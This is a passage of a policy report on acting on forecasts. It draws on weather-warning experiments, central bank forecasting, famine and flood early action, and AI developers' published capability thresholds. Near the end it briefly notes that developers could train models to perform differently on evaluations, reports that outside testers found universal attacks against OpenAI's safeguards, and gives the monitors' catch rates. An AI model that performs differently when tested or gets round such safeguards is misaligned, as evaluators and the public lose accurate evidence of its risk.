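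Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc ran a longer version of the game for a 2012 paper. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the first of the paper's three experiments, in which 304 University of Washington students decided whether to salt on each of 120 nights. Salting cost $1,000 and the penalty was $6,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. Some students saw only the temperature forecast. Others also saw a statement of its uncertainty, advice on whether to salt, or both. Joslyn and LeClerc also made the forecasts less accurate for some groups.

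Students who saw the uncertainty trusted the forecast more and made better decisions, salting more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with a stated uncertainty gave the best results. When forecasts were less accurate, students trusted them less and salted less often, and their trust stayed low even after accuracy improved. Trust fell less among students who had seen the uncertainty, probably because they had been told to expect some misses.

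This is encouraging for AI forecasters, whose forecasts are often wrong, but it may not hold for low probabilities. LeClerc cites an earlier version of the game, by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009), in which stating the probability did not help on nights when freezing was unlikely but salting was still the better choice. Someone who reads "10 per cent" may treat it as "no". Many of the AI risks that worry governments are unlikely but would be very damaging, so forecasters should probably also state the probability at which action becomes worthwhile.

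Ranges seem to help as well. In three experiments, *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* compared single-temperature forecasts with ranges that had a stated chance of containing the true value. People who saw ranges were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) found that the advantage of ranges held in a much wider group than students, regardless of education.

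### Warnings that prove false

Someone who follows the right rule in the salting game will often salt for nothing. If salting costs $1,000 and the penalty is $5,000, the right rule is to salt once the chance of freezing reaches 20 per cent, and four out of five warnings at exactly that level will be false alarms. Officials who prepare for a dangerous AI capability face the same difficulty. If they finish when the chance of its arrival is one in ten, as in the earlier example where lateness is nine times as bad as earliness, they will be early nine times out of ten, and critics will be able to say that they panicked.

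LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested how false alarms affect later decisions. They used the costs in this example and had a computer program advise 354 students when to salt roads. Some groups received more false alarms than others. Students followed the advice less when it had often been wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the researchers considered this the first controlled evidence of a "cry wolf" effect and called the effect moderate.

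Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often students followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing improved both. It also avoids the drawback of cutting false alarms, which a forecaster can only do by waiting for stronger evidence and therefore missing more real events. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) draws the same lesson for storm warnings. A government that publishes an AI trigger could therefore state in advance the chance that the measure will be ready too soon.

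### Trust in numbers and in the people behind them

Officials and scientists often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. One group read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The last group read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

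The table gives the combined results of all four experiments as differences, in standard deviations, from the group that saw only a figure. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| How the text stated the uncertainty | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range around the figure | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence without numbers | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

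Giving a range slightly reduced readers' trust in the figure and barely affected their trust in its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty reduced trust more, perhaps because readers could imagine an error of any size. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers did not notice any uncertainty either. The last of the four experiments used figures on migration, which divides the British public, and people reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way whatever their views on immigration.

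In October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues varied how a live BBC News story reported the unemployment rate. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions about it, those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures and again found that giving a range lowered trust in the number only slightly or not at all, and had no effect on trust in the source.

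Average reactions to ranges hide some disagreement among people. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 per cent of participants in a group of earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

These results are of limited use for AI forecasts because the figures described the present or the recent past, and the ranges were mostly modest. A forecast that gives a capability an 80 per cent chance of arriving between 15 and 88 months from now expresses much more uncertainty than anything participants were shown. Halving or doubling the width of a range also did not significantly change how certain participants found the figure, although the width is often the most important part of a forecast for an official choosing a starting date.

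As van der Bles and colleagues point out, people should trust a figure somewhat less when they learn that it is less certain than they had thought, so more trust is not always better. In the weather experiments, stating uncertainty was valuable because it let people tell good forecasts from bad ones.

### Telling people when advanced AI will arrive

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasting an earlier date for advanced AI makes people more worried or more willing to support a government response. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each was given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then said when they expected to lose their jobs to automation,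 how worried they were and which policies they supported.

The three forecasts tested in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) together raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences, according to the abstract. Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried or increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable than a claim that mass job losses were less than two years away.

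With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of roughly 0.16 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have detected any large effect of the date. But it did not measure whether participants believed the forecast, and if they didn't, the null result is weak evidence about people who would believe it. The forecasts also included no probability, range or reasoning. Americans in late 2026 have seen much more capable AI than the participants had, and might find an early date easier to believe.

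The content of a warning may matter more than its date. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a University of Zurich experiment with over 10,000 people. Stories about future catastrophe raised concern, but participants still cared more about present harms such as bias and disinformation. A labour ministry that wants public support for retraining might do better to describe workers who have already lost their jobs than to publish an earlier forecast date.

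Most of these surveys record opinions, which people can state without acting on them. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to measuring action by checking whether 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy signed online petitions. They found widespread pessimism about AI but did not vary its arrival date. Two registered experiments also measure behaviour. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, from June 2026, records whether people sign up for training, and *Anticipating AI*, which began in July 2025, covers what they choose to learn. Both concern private choices, which workers can make without waiting for a parliament to act.

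### Officials, speed and assumptions

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser asked national security professionals to judge hypothetical military and intelligence proposals using probabilities stated in either numbers or words. Those who read numbers were less willing to approve risky actions and more inclined to gather more information first. That caution may be good judgment before a raid, but in AI policy it could make a measure late, because gathering information uses up lead time.

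Almost no experiments have measured how soon people act on a forecast in a way that bears on policy. Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues (2012), in *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts*, found that people responded faster to a graph of the uncertainty than to a table, but understanding a chart slightly faster will not make a minister introduce a bill earlier. The salting game cannot measure early action, because salt works the same night and players have no reason to act before then. Evaluations of cash payments made before a flood come closer, but they test the whole payment system along with the forecast.

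Stating uncertainty should not always make people act sooner. A wide range of forecast dates is a reason to start early only for officials who think acting too late is worse than acting too early. Experimenters could give officials the earlier example, in which a measure takes 18 months to take effect and a capability is expected in 36 months, with and without the range of dates. They could tell the officials the consequences of the measure taking effect too early or too late, then record the month each official chooses to start.

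The salting game is much easier than real policy. Students learn immediately whether they were right and get 120 attempts, while legislators may wait years for an answer and get one attempt. Players know the cost of salt and the size of the penalty, but nobody knows how much harm a stolen model would do. Players decide without needing anyone else's vote. LeClerc also studied climate decisions, including ones without feedback, and found that stated uncertainty generally helped there too, although those participants were still deciding alone on a problem that a researcher had written.

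The computer in Roulston's game drew each night's temperature from the distribution behind the forecast, so the stated probabilities were correct. But people who forecast AI progress have often been overconfident. If a forecast in Joslyn and LeClerc's game gives a 10 per cent chance of freezing when the true chance is 30 per cent, a player who trusts it doesn't salt the roads and loses $1,800 on average, instead of paying $1,000 for salt. A precise probability helps only if it is roughly right, and officials cannot check AI forecasts as quickly as road managers can check weather forecasts.

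None of these experiments tests whether publishing a forecast's assumptions improves decisions or brings them forward. The closest idea in van der Bles and colleagues' work is "indirect uncertainty", or doubt about the quality of the evidence behind a number, but they leave its effects to future research. Knowing a forecast's assumptions could matter most when one of them fails. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officials the same date and range, telling only one group that the forecast assumes a four-month doubling time, and later telling both that the doubling time has fallen to two months. The officials who knew the assumption should be quicker to see that their starting date is now too late.

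## Central banks and famine relief: acting on published forecasts

Central banks and relief agencies routinely act on uncertain forecasts, and they have to act early because their measures take time to work. A change in interest rates has most of its effect on inflation after roughly one to two years. A relief agency may need months to raise money, buy food and move it, and by then families may have sold the livestock they depend on. Central banks and relief agencies both publish their forecasts, so their history gives some evidence on whether publication leads to timely action.

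### Steering by the inflation forecast

A central bank that raises interest rates only once inflation is above target will always be late. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson worked out an alternative in *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (1997). Leaving out random shocks, a simplified version of his model has two equations:

inflation next year = inflation now + a × output gap now

output gap next year = b × output gap now − c × (interest rate now − inflation now − r)

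The output gap is the percentage by which production exceeds what the economy can sustain, and r is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. A rate rise this year lowers production next year, which reduces inflation the year after. Svensson calls this two-year delay the control lag. The bank cannot change next year's inflation, so it should choose the rate that brings its inflation forecast for two years ahead to the target.

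Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.6, c is 0.8 and r is 1 per cent. Inflation is on target at 2 per cent and the interest rate is at its neutral level of 3 per cent, but production is 1 per cent too high. Inflation will be 2.5 per cent next year whatever the bank does. If the bank leaves the rate at 3 per cent, inflation will reach 2.8 per cent the year after. To bring the two-year forecast back to 2 per cent, it has to raise the rate to 5 per cent now, although inflation is still on target. If it waits a year, it will need a rate of almost 6 per cent, and inflation will return to target a year later than if it had acted now.

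A bank that also cares about jobs and production can bring the forecast back to target more slowly. Svensson thought the method would also make a central bank easier to monitor, because outsiders can compare a published forecast with the target immediately. If they judged the bank by the outcome instead, they would have to wait two years and then argue about how much of it was bad luck.

### Fan charts and what publication changed

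In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford names the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as the most striking users of forecast targeting. These banks justify their decisions in large part by discussing their projections publicly. At the Bank of England, a nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate and has a legal duty to keep prices stable, which the government defines as 2 per cent inflation. Work on each quarterly forecast, which covers the next three years, begins about six weeks before the committee meets.

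Since 1996 the Bank has drawn its inflation forecast as a fan chart. The darkest band marks the most likely outcomes, lighter bands on either side mark less likely ones, and the whole fan should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. The fan widens further into the future because forecasts for later years have larger errors.

Economists have found that publishing forecasts changes what other people expect. Paul Hubert's *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?* (2015) found that central banks' inflation forecasts influenced private ones in all five countries it examined, including Britain. *The Role of Central Bank Transparency for Guiding Private Sector Forecasts* (2012), by Ehrmann, Eijffinger and Fratzscher, found that private forecasters in twelve advanced economies disagreed less when their central bank disclosed more. *Central Bank Communication and Monetary Policy*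 (2008), a research survey by Alan Blinder and colleagues, concluded that communication can move financial markets and make interest rate decisions easier to predict.

These studies do not show that a committee raises rates earlier because it has published a forecast. Many central banks also became independent and adopted an inflation target at about the time they began publishing forecasts, so the effect of publication is hard to isolate.

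Expectations can nevertheless bring forward the effect of a policy. After war broke out in Iran in February 2026 and energy prices rose, the Bank of England waited just over eight months to raise rates, but traders immediately expected a rise. *Ignore the rate rise, worry about the forecast* (Pittaway, 2026) reports that mortgage rates went up by about a percentage point while the Bank held its rate, which cost a typical first-time buyer an extra £140 a month. Part of the tightening had reached households before the committee voted for it. Traders might have expected higher rates even without a published forecast, and they had decades of evidence about how the Bank reacts to inflation. AI companies have no comparable evidence about how a government will react to a capability forecast, so they have less reason to prepare before a law passes.

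Publishing a forecast can distort it if the forecast is also used to judge policy. Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's committee, describes how this happened in the speech *Central reservations*. The Bank assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets, and the public judges that path by the inflation forecast for two or three years ahead. If the forecast is too far from 2 per cent, the committee has a reason to adjust it by judgement. Taylor calculates that recent forecasts reached the target only by implicitly assuming boosts to demand, which never arrived. From February 2025 to February 2026, the forecasts persistently overestimated inflation.

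### The misses of 2021 and 2022

British inflation peaked at over 11 per cent in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2025). Two years earlier it had been below 1 per cent. Interest rate changes take one to two years to work, so to prevent the peak, the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee would have had to raise rates during the pandemic or soon after it, when nobody had forecast the peak.

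The Bank then invited Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), he compared its record with those of private forecasters and six other central banks. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square, in percentage points) in forecasts of British inflation one year ahead.

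| Period | Bank of England | Average of private forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Early 2020 to early 2021 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 | 4.60 | 4.67 |

The Bank's forecasts were about as poor as everyone else's. Its errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the private forecasters, so the committee would not have spotted the errors by comparing forecasts. AI forecasters are likely to have the same problem because they rely on much of the same evidence.

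A range built from past forecast errors can be too narrow if later errors are larger. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 90 per cent band based only on the quiet years from 2015 to 2019 extends about one percentage point either side of the forecast. The typical error during the inflation that followed was more than four times that.

Explanations of the miss differ in how much they blame the Bank. Taylor cites the Bank's first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, from January 2026, which traces much of the peak error to the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and to other global factors. Bank staff fed the actual energy prices into the models they had used in August 2021 and measured how much of the error disappeared. This is a fair test of the models, but part of the wider accounting uses an estimate that staff made afterwards, because global goods prices had a larger effect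 than the models implied. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* is more critical, and argues that the Bank at first treated the spike as temporary, probably because it was too confident that households and firms would go on expecting low inflation.

Publishing its errors had not always led the Bank to correct them either. The Bank of England's *Forecast errors* quotes a 2012 review that found the Bank had persistently forecast too much growth and too little inflation. Bernanke found that one possible reason was that staff made each forecast by adjusting the last one. Small adjustments can hide a fault in the underlying model, so he wanted staff to report large errors and their causes to the committee. Repeated errors in the same direction are a particularly strong sign that a model needs rethinking.

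*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) formally evaluated the Bank's inflation forecasts and found that they were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. Abandoning the forecasts would therefore not have helped, because the committee would still have had to estimate inflation a year or two ahead, and a simple rule would probably not have given it a better estimate.

### Scenarios beside the central forecast

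Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including that the Bank drop its fan charts because they had weak conceptual foundations, attracted little public attention and gave little information that the Bank could not provide more directly. He recommended that it instead publish its past forecast errors, a discussion of the risks, and selected scenarios that show what would happen if an important assumption failed. For example, a scenario in which energy prices stay high can show the public how the committee would probably respond.

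The case for scenarios came partly from forecasts whose assumptions few people believed. In February 2021 the Bank assumed, by convention, that the government would let its furlough scheme (which paid the wages of idle workers) expire. Most people expected an extension, and the government soon announced one, so unemployment turned out lower than forecast. In November 2022, partly because of its assumptions about matters such as interest rates, the Bank forecast a long recession that never came. Both forecasts were conditional, so reading them as plain predictions would have been misleading. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues' 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A government considering a slowdown needs a second forecast without that assumption.

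Critics doubted that scenarios would make policy clearer. In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists who follow the Bank. One of them, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price, warned that using scenarios to give guidance on interest rates might raise British risk premia, the extra return investors demand for bearing uncertainty.

The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 recommendations, but it has kept the fan charts so far. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, explain that the Bank would continue to publish them "for now", with their width based on past forecast errors. The committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of skewing the charts, keep a central projection, and add scenarios where they were useful.

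Six months later, the war in the Middle East made energy prices so uncertain that the Bank left out the central projection. Its April 2026 report contained three scenarios, each with a larger energy shock and, in general, more persistent wage and price rises than the one before. Taylor objected that changing both at once made it hard to see what each contributed. He plotted all nine combinations of the assumptions and found that the wage and price effects made little difference in the first year and much more in the second and third. He also thought the public needed some idea of how likely each scenario was. Bank staff used option prices to place the energy prices in the worst scenario at about the 95th percentile.

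A decision-maker with a long lead time also needs probabilities, because the completion rule uses the chance of arrival, and scenarios without probabilities don't provide it. Laboratory experiments found that ranges help people decide, which is another reason to keep the fan chart, although players in those experiments had little else to read. AI forecasters could publish a distribution of dates with two or three scenarios that explain its early and late ends.

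In its July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, the Bank of England took a similar approach, again publishing a central projection, alongside a milder and a more adverse scenario. Inflation had fallen to 2.6 per cent, and the committee voted six to three to keep the interest rate at 3.75 per cent. It judged that high inflation was a greater risk than low inflation, but also considered the harm that reacting too strongly could do.

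The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee raised interest rates to 4 per cent on 5 November. Its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) puts inflation at 3.5 per cent in September and forecasts around 5 per cent by the middle of 2027. There was only limited evidence that energy costs were feeding into other prices and wages, so the committee was acting largely on the forecast. The Business Times' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023* notes that the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank had already raised rates, and that Catherine Mann, a member of the committee, had complained in October that it was slow to act. Governor Andrew Bailey defended the timing by saying that British rates had been higher than those elsewhere when the war began and that investors had been expecting cuts.

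### Warnings before the Somali famine

Relief agencies have had forecasts of hunger for decades. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the American government set up after the Ethiopian famine of the 1980s, combines rainfall forecasts with reports on harvests, food prices and malnutrition. In August 2010 it warned that a weather pattern called La Niña would probably bring poor rains to the Horn of Africa later that year. The rains failed, and in March 2011 the network warned that famine was possible in parts of southern Somalia if the next rains failed too, which they did.

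The United Nations declared famine in two areas of Somalia on 20 July 2011, about eleven months after the first warning. Large sums arrived only after the declaration. The UN's appeal for the country rose from about $530 million at the start of the year to more than $1 billion, and donors met most of it. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson (2013) later estimated that the crisis caused 258,000 deaths from October 2010 to April 2012, about half of them among children under five. Deaths were already near their peak in May, two months before the declaration.

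*A Dangerous Delay* (2012), by the charities Oxfam and Save the Children, blames a system in which donors wait for proof of a crisis. The warnings were public and fairly specific, but no donor had agreed what it would do at a given level of risk, so each new bulletin led to another discussion. Rob Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), for the British think tank Chatham House, adds that politicians have little to gain from acting early, because they may have to answer for money spent on a famine that never happens and get no credit for preventing one.

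War is the main rival explanation. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and kept out many aid agencies. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, had stopped work in most of the south in January 2010. The United States had listed al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation, so an agency that paid it a road toll risked prosecution. American officials relaxed their rules only after the declaration of famine. A donor with money set aside would still have struggled to deliver food, but it could have sent cash sooner through Somali traders, a method agencies later used widely.

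### Money agreed before the flood

Forecast-based finance, also called anticipatory action, is meant to remove the discussion between a warning and a payment. An agency decides in advance which forecast will trigger a payment, how large the payment will be and who will spend it. The Red Cross developed the method over the 2010s, and the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund tried it in Bangladesh in 2020.

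The plan covered the Jamuna, a river that floods most summers and sometimes submerges whole districts. It had two triggers. Agencies would get ready if a global flood model gave a more than 50 per cent chance that the river's flow would exceed its one-in-five-year level for three days. They would pay out if Bangladesh's forecasters then expected the water to pass a set height within five days. The forecasts met the first trigger on 4 July 2020 and the second on 11 July. The fund released about $5.2 million to three UN agencies before the worst of the flooding.

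The World Food Programme used its share to send 4,500 taka (about $53) by mobile phone to 23,434 households. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues evaluated these payments with a telephone survey about three months later, comparing recipients with similar households that the programme could not include in the few days available. Recipients were 36 per cent less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. After three months, they were also eating somewhat better, had lost fewer assets and had taken on less expensive debt.

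The programme did not assign the payments at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the survey missed, such as how well connected they were. More importantly, the comparison households received no cash from the programme. The study is good evidence that $53 helped families through a flood, but it cannot show how much less the same $53 would have helped a month later. Measuring that would require an experiment that paid one group before the flood and another afterwards.

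### Lead time against false alarms

An earlier forecast gives agencies more time, but it is wrong more often. An example with invented figures shows the trade-off that designers face. Suppose a damaging flood comes in 20 years out of 100, and a full programme costs $5 million each time it runs. Acting on a ten-day forecast leaves enough time to move animals and stored food to safety, and prevents $15 million of losses when a flood follows. Acting on a five-day forecast prevents $9 million. A third design spends $1 million on preparation at the ten-day alarm and the other $4 million only if the five-day forecast confirms it, and prevents $14 million.

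| Over 100 years | Ten-day trigger | Five-day trigger | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods with a full payout | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| False alarms with a full payout | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Spending | $140 million | $110 million | $96 million |
| Losses prevented | $240 million | $162 million | $210 million |
| Net gain | $100 million | $52 million | $114 million |

The ten-day trigger does almost twice as much good as the five-day trigger, even though 43 per cent of its payouts are false alarms, compared with 18 per cent for the five-day trigger. This advantage depends on how much loss the extra days of warning prevent, and it would disappear if ten days' warning prevented only $12 million of losses per flood.

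The two-stage design does best because most of its false alarms cost only $1 million, but it misses one more flood than the ten-day trigger because the second forecast sometimes fails to confirm a correct first one. A government could split an AI measure in the same way, with drafting and hiring first and the legal duties second.

### Publication or prior commitment

Comparing Somalia with Bangladesh suggests that prior commitments to act, rather than published forecasts alone, made action timely. A wider set of cases only partly supports this.

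| Case | Money and decider settled in advance | Automatic trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 2010–11 | No | No | Large funding came after the declaration of famine |
| Somalia, 2017 | Mostly not | No | Large funding came within months of the warnings |
| Bangladesh, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Payments began before the worst flooding |
| Bank of England, 2021–22 | Decider and policy tool | No | Rates first rose with inflation already above 5 per cent |
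| Bank of England, 2026 | Decider and policy tool | No | Rates rose eight months into the energy shock, before the forecast peak |

The forecasts were public in all five cases, so publication alone cannot explain why some responses came sooner than others. Publication may still be necessary for an early response. Agencies in Bangladesh could agree on a trigger because they all had the same flood forecasts and could check how those had performed.

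Somalia in 2017 fits the commitment explanation least well. The rains had failed again, and forecasters warned of another famine. Donors gave several hundred million dollars in the first half of the year without an automatic trigger, and the country avoided famine. Donors remembered the 2011 famine, aid agencies could reach more of the country, and Somalia had a government they could work with. Shame over a recent failure may also produce early action, although planners cannot arrange it.

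Bangladesh was also much easier to help than Somalia had been. The programme cost $5.2 million, compared with an appeal of over $1 billion, and agencies could reach the flooded districts. The second trigger came only days before the flood, when forecasts are fairly reliable, whereas donors in 2010 had to judge the effects of a rain failure that had not yet happened. A small fund can also accept a false alarm that a large donor would have to defend in parliament. There is also a selection effect, because agencies are more likely to evaluate and publicise a trigger that worked than one that missed a flood.

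The Bank of England's experience shows another limit of prior commitment. Its committee has had a target, a policy tool and the legal power to use it since the late 1990s, and it can act within a day. It was still late to raise rates when inflation rose in 2021, as were the other central banks that Bernanke examined. An automatic trigger based on the Bank's own forecast would not have helped, because the forecast was far too low. Prior commitment shortens the time between a forecast and a decision, but any error in the forecast carries over into the policy.

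Commitment therefore explains well why Bangladesh needed days instead of weeks, but it explains less well why Somalia needed most of a year. Researchers could test it better by comparing floods of similar size in the same districts before and after agencies agreed on a trigger. That would hold the country, the river and most of the aid agencies constant.

### What carries over to AI

The Bank of England gets a new inflation figure every month, sets interest rates eight times a year and can look back over decades of its own forecasts. Flood forecasters learn within days whether they were right, while AI forecasters may wait years to check a single forecast. An AI fan chart based on past errors would have to use the short and selective record described earlier, and the Bank's experience shows that even a much longer record can understate the next error.

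AI policy also lacks an agreed measure and a named official who must act on it. Britain's inflation target uses one published index, and the nine people who set interest rates have to explain their votes publicly. The Jamuna's height at a gauging station is even harder to dispute. AI time horizons are much easier to dispute, and ministries, regulators and companies may each think that someone else should act on them. A government could pass a law naming the test, the body that runs it and the official who must respond within a fixed number of days, even before it agrees on when any capability will arrive.

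Unlike rivers, AI developers can respond to triggers. A company that knows which score will bring a new duty into force can delay the test, hold back its best model or train the model to perform differently on the test. This strengthens the case for using outside testers and for basing a trigger on more than one measure.

Mistakes in AI policy are also harder to undo. A central bank that raises interest rates by mistake can lower them at its next meeting, and a relief agency that pays out for a flood that never comes has still given cash to poor families. A law that mistakenly keeps useful models off the market for two years brings no comparable benefit. Pre-agreed triggers are therefore better suited to preparatory work than to bans. A government could budget annual funding for this work before any model reaches the trigger, so that the official who has to respond does not need to request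 it first.

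## AI developers that forecast their own risk thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish their own capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rates models High or Critical in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, pairs capabilities with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that become stricter at higher levels.

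OpenAI and Anthropic have each warned that an upcoming model might reach one of the company's risk thresholds. The table shows the time from each warning to the day the company began treating a model as having reached that threshold.

| Threshold | Warning published | Company applied the threshold | Months of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 4.7 |
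| The same | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | 19 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 2.6 |
| The same | 10 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 2.9 |

The longest warning gave less than five months' notice. A government that learned of the risk from these warnings would have been too late to legislate, since even the well-prepared version of the audit law described earlier needs ten months. The companies could cope with short notice because they had started preparing before they published the warnings.

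### OpenAI's forecast in biology

In OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (a developer's safety report on a model) described the company's models in February 2025 as "on the cusp" of this threshold and expected them to cross it "in the near future". OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) repeated the forecast on 18 June. Neither document gave a date or a probability. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High. The forecast was so loose that it would have looked equally correct if the model had arrived a year later.

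Twenty-nine days after the June notice, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users, and treated it as High. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In one test, people without a background in biology answered questions about two dangerous biological agents. They averaged 50.5 per cent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 per cent without it on one topic, and 36.9 per cent with it and 37.8 per cent without it on the other. OpenAI had designed the test to detect only a large effect, so the test could have missed a moderate one. The next month, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating, again without definitive evidence.

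Strictly speaking, then, OpenAI had forecast its own decision. The July rating shows that the company became unsure whether its model was below the threshold, not that the model had crossed it. The rating may well have come before the capability. In the Active Site trial described earlier, novices with mid-2025 language models did no better in the laboratory than those with only the internet.

OpenAI had been preparing the safeguards for much longer than 29 days. It described them as building on more than a year of work, which must have started by the summer of 2024, well before either published warning. By June 2025, o3 already had early versions of them, including training to refuse dangerous requests and monitors that blocked suspicious answers. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran all traffic through a fast classifier that picked out anything about biology. A slower reasoning model then checked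 whether the answer was safe to show.

Outside testers had time to find faults before the release. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, each able to get round the protections for a wide range of questions, and OpenAI patched them all. In a set of deliberately hard cases, the reasoning monitor caught 84 per cent of the answers it should have caught. About 35 per cent of the answers it flagged were acceptable, so acting early hindered legitimate biologists. OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version, but the programme was not ready at launch.

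### High in cybersecurity

OpenAI gave a similar warning about hacking on 19 November 2025, when its *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) forecast that models would reach the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". Three weeks later, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gave some of the evidence. OpenAI's models' scores in capture-the-flag contests, where players search for hidden text in deliberately vulnerable systems, had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. The company was now planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'".

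This planning assumption was more useful than a vague date because it required OpenAI's staff to have safeguards ready for the next release, whichever model turned out to need them. On 5 February 2026, 57 days after the December notice, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI reached this rating. The company used three tests as early warnings, covering capture-the-flag problems, attacks on web applications and multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Doing well on all three is necessary for High capability but does not prove it, because the tests lack the active defences of a real target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability and applied the safeguards.

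The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI judges with a web application test. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent on that test, and its successor scored 90. With 34 problems and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts. The two models scored the same on the capture-the-flag test. A small change in a test or its pass mark could therefore have moved the rating one release earlier or later.

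The safeguards promised in December were mostly ready. Fortune (2026) lists refusal training, automated monitoring, vetted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement that draws on intelligence about attackers. OpenAI launched the vetted access as a pilot on the day of the rating, with $10 million of free model use for defenders (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). These measures were mainly meant to stop customers from misusing the model.

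### Critical, and the incident at Hugging Face

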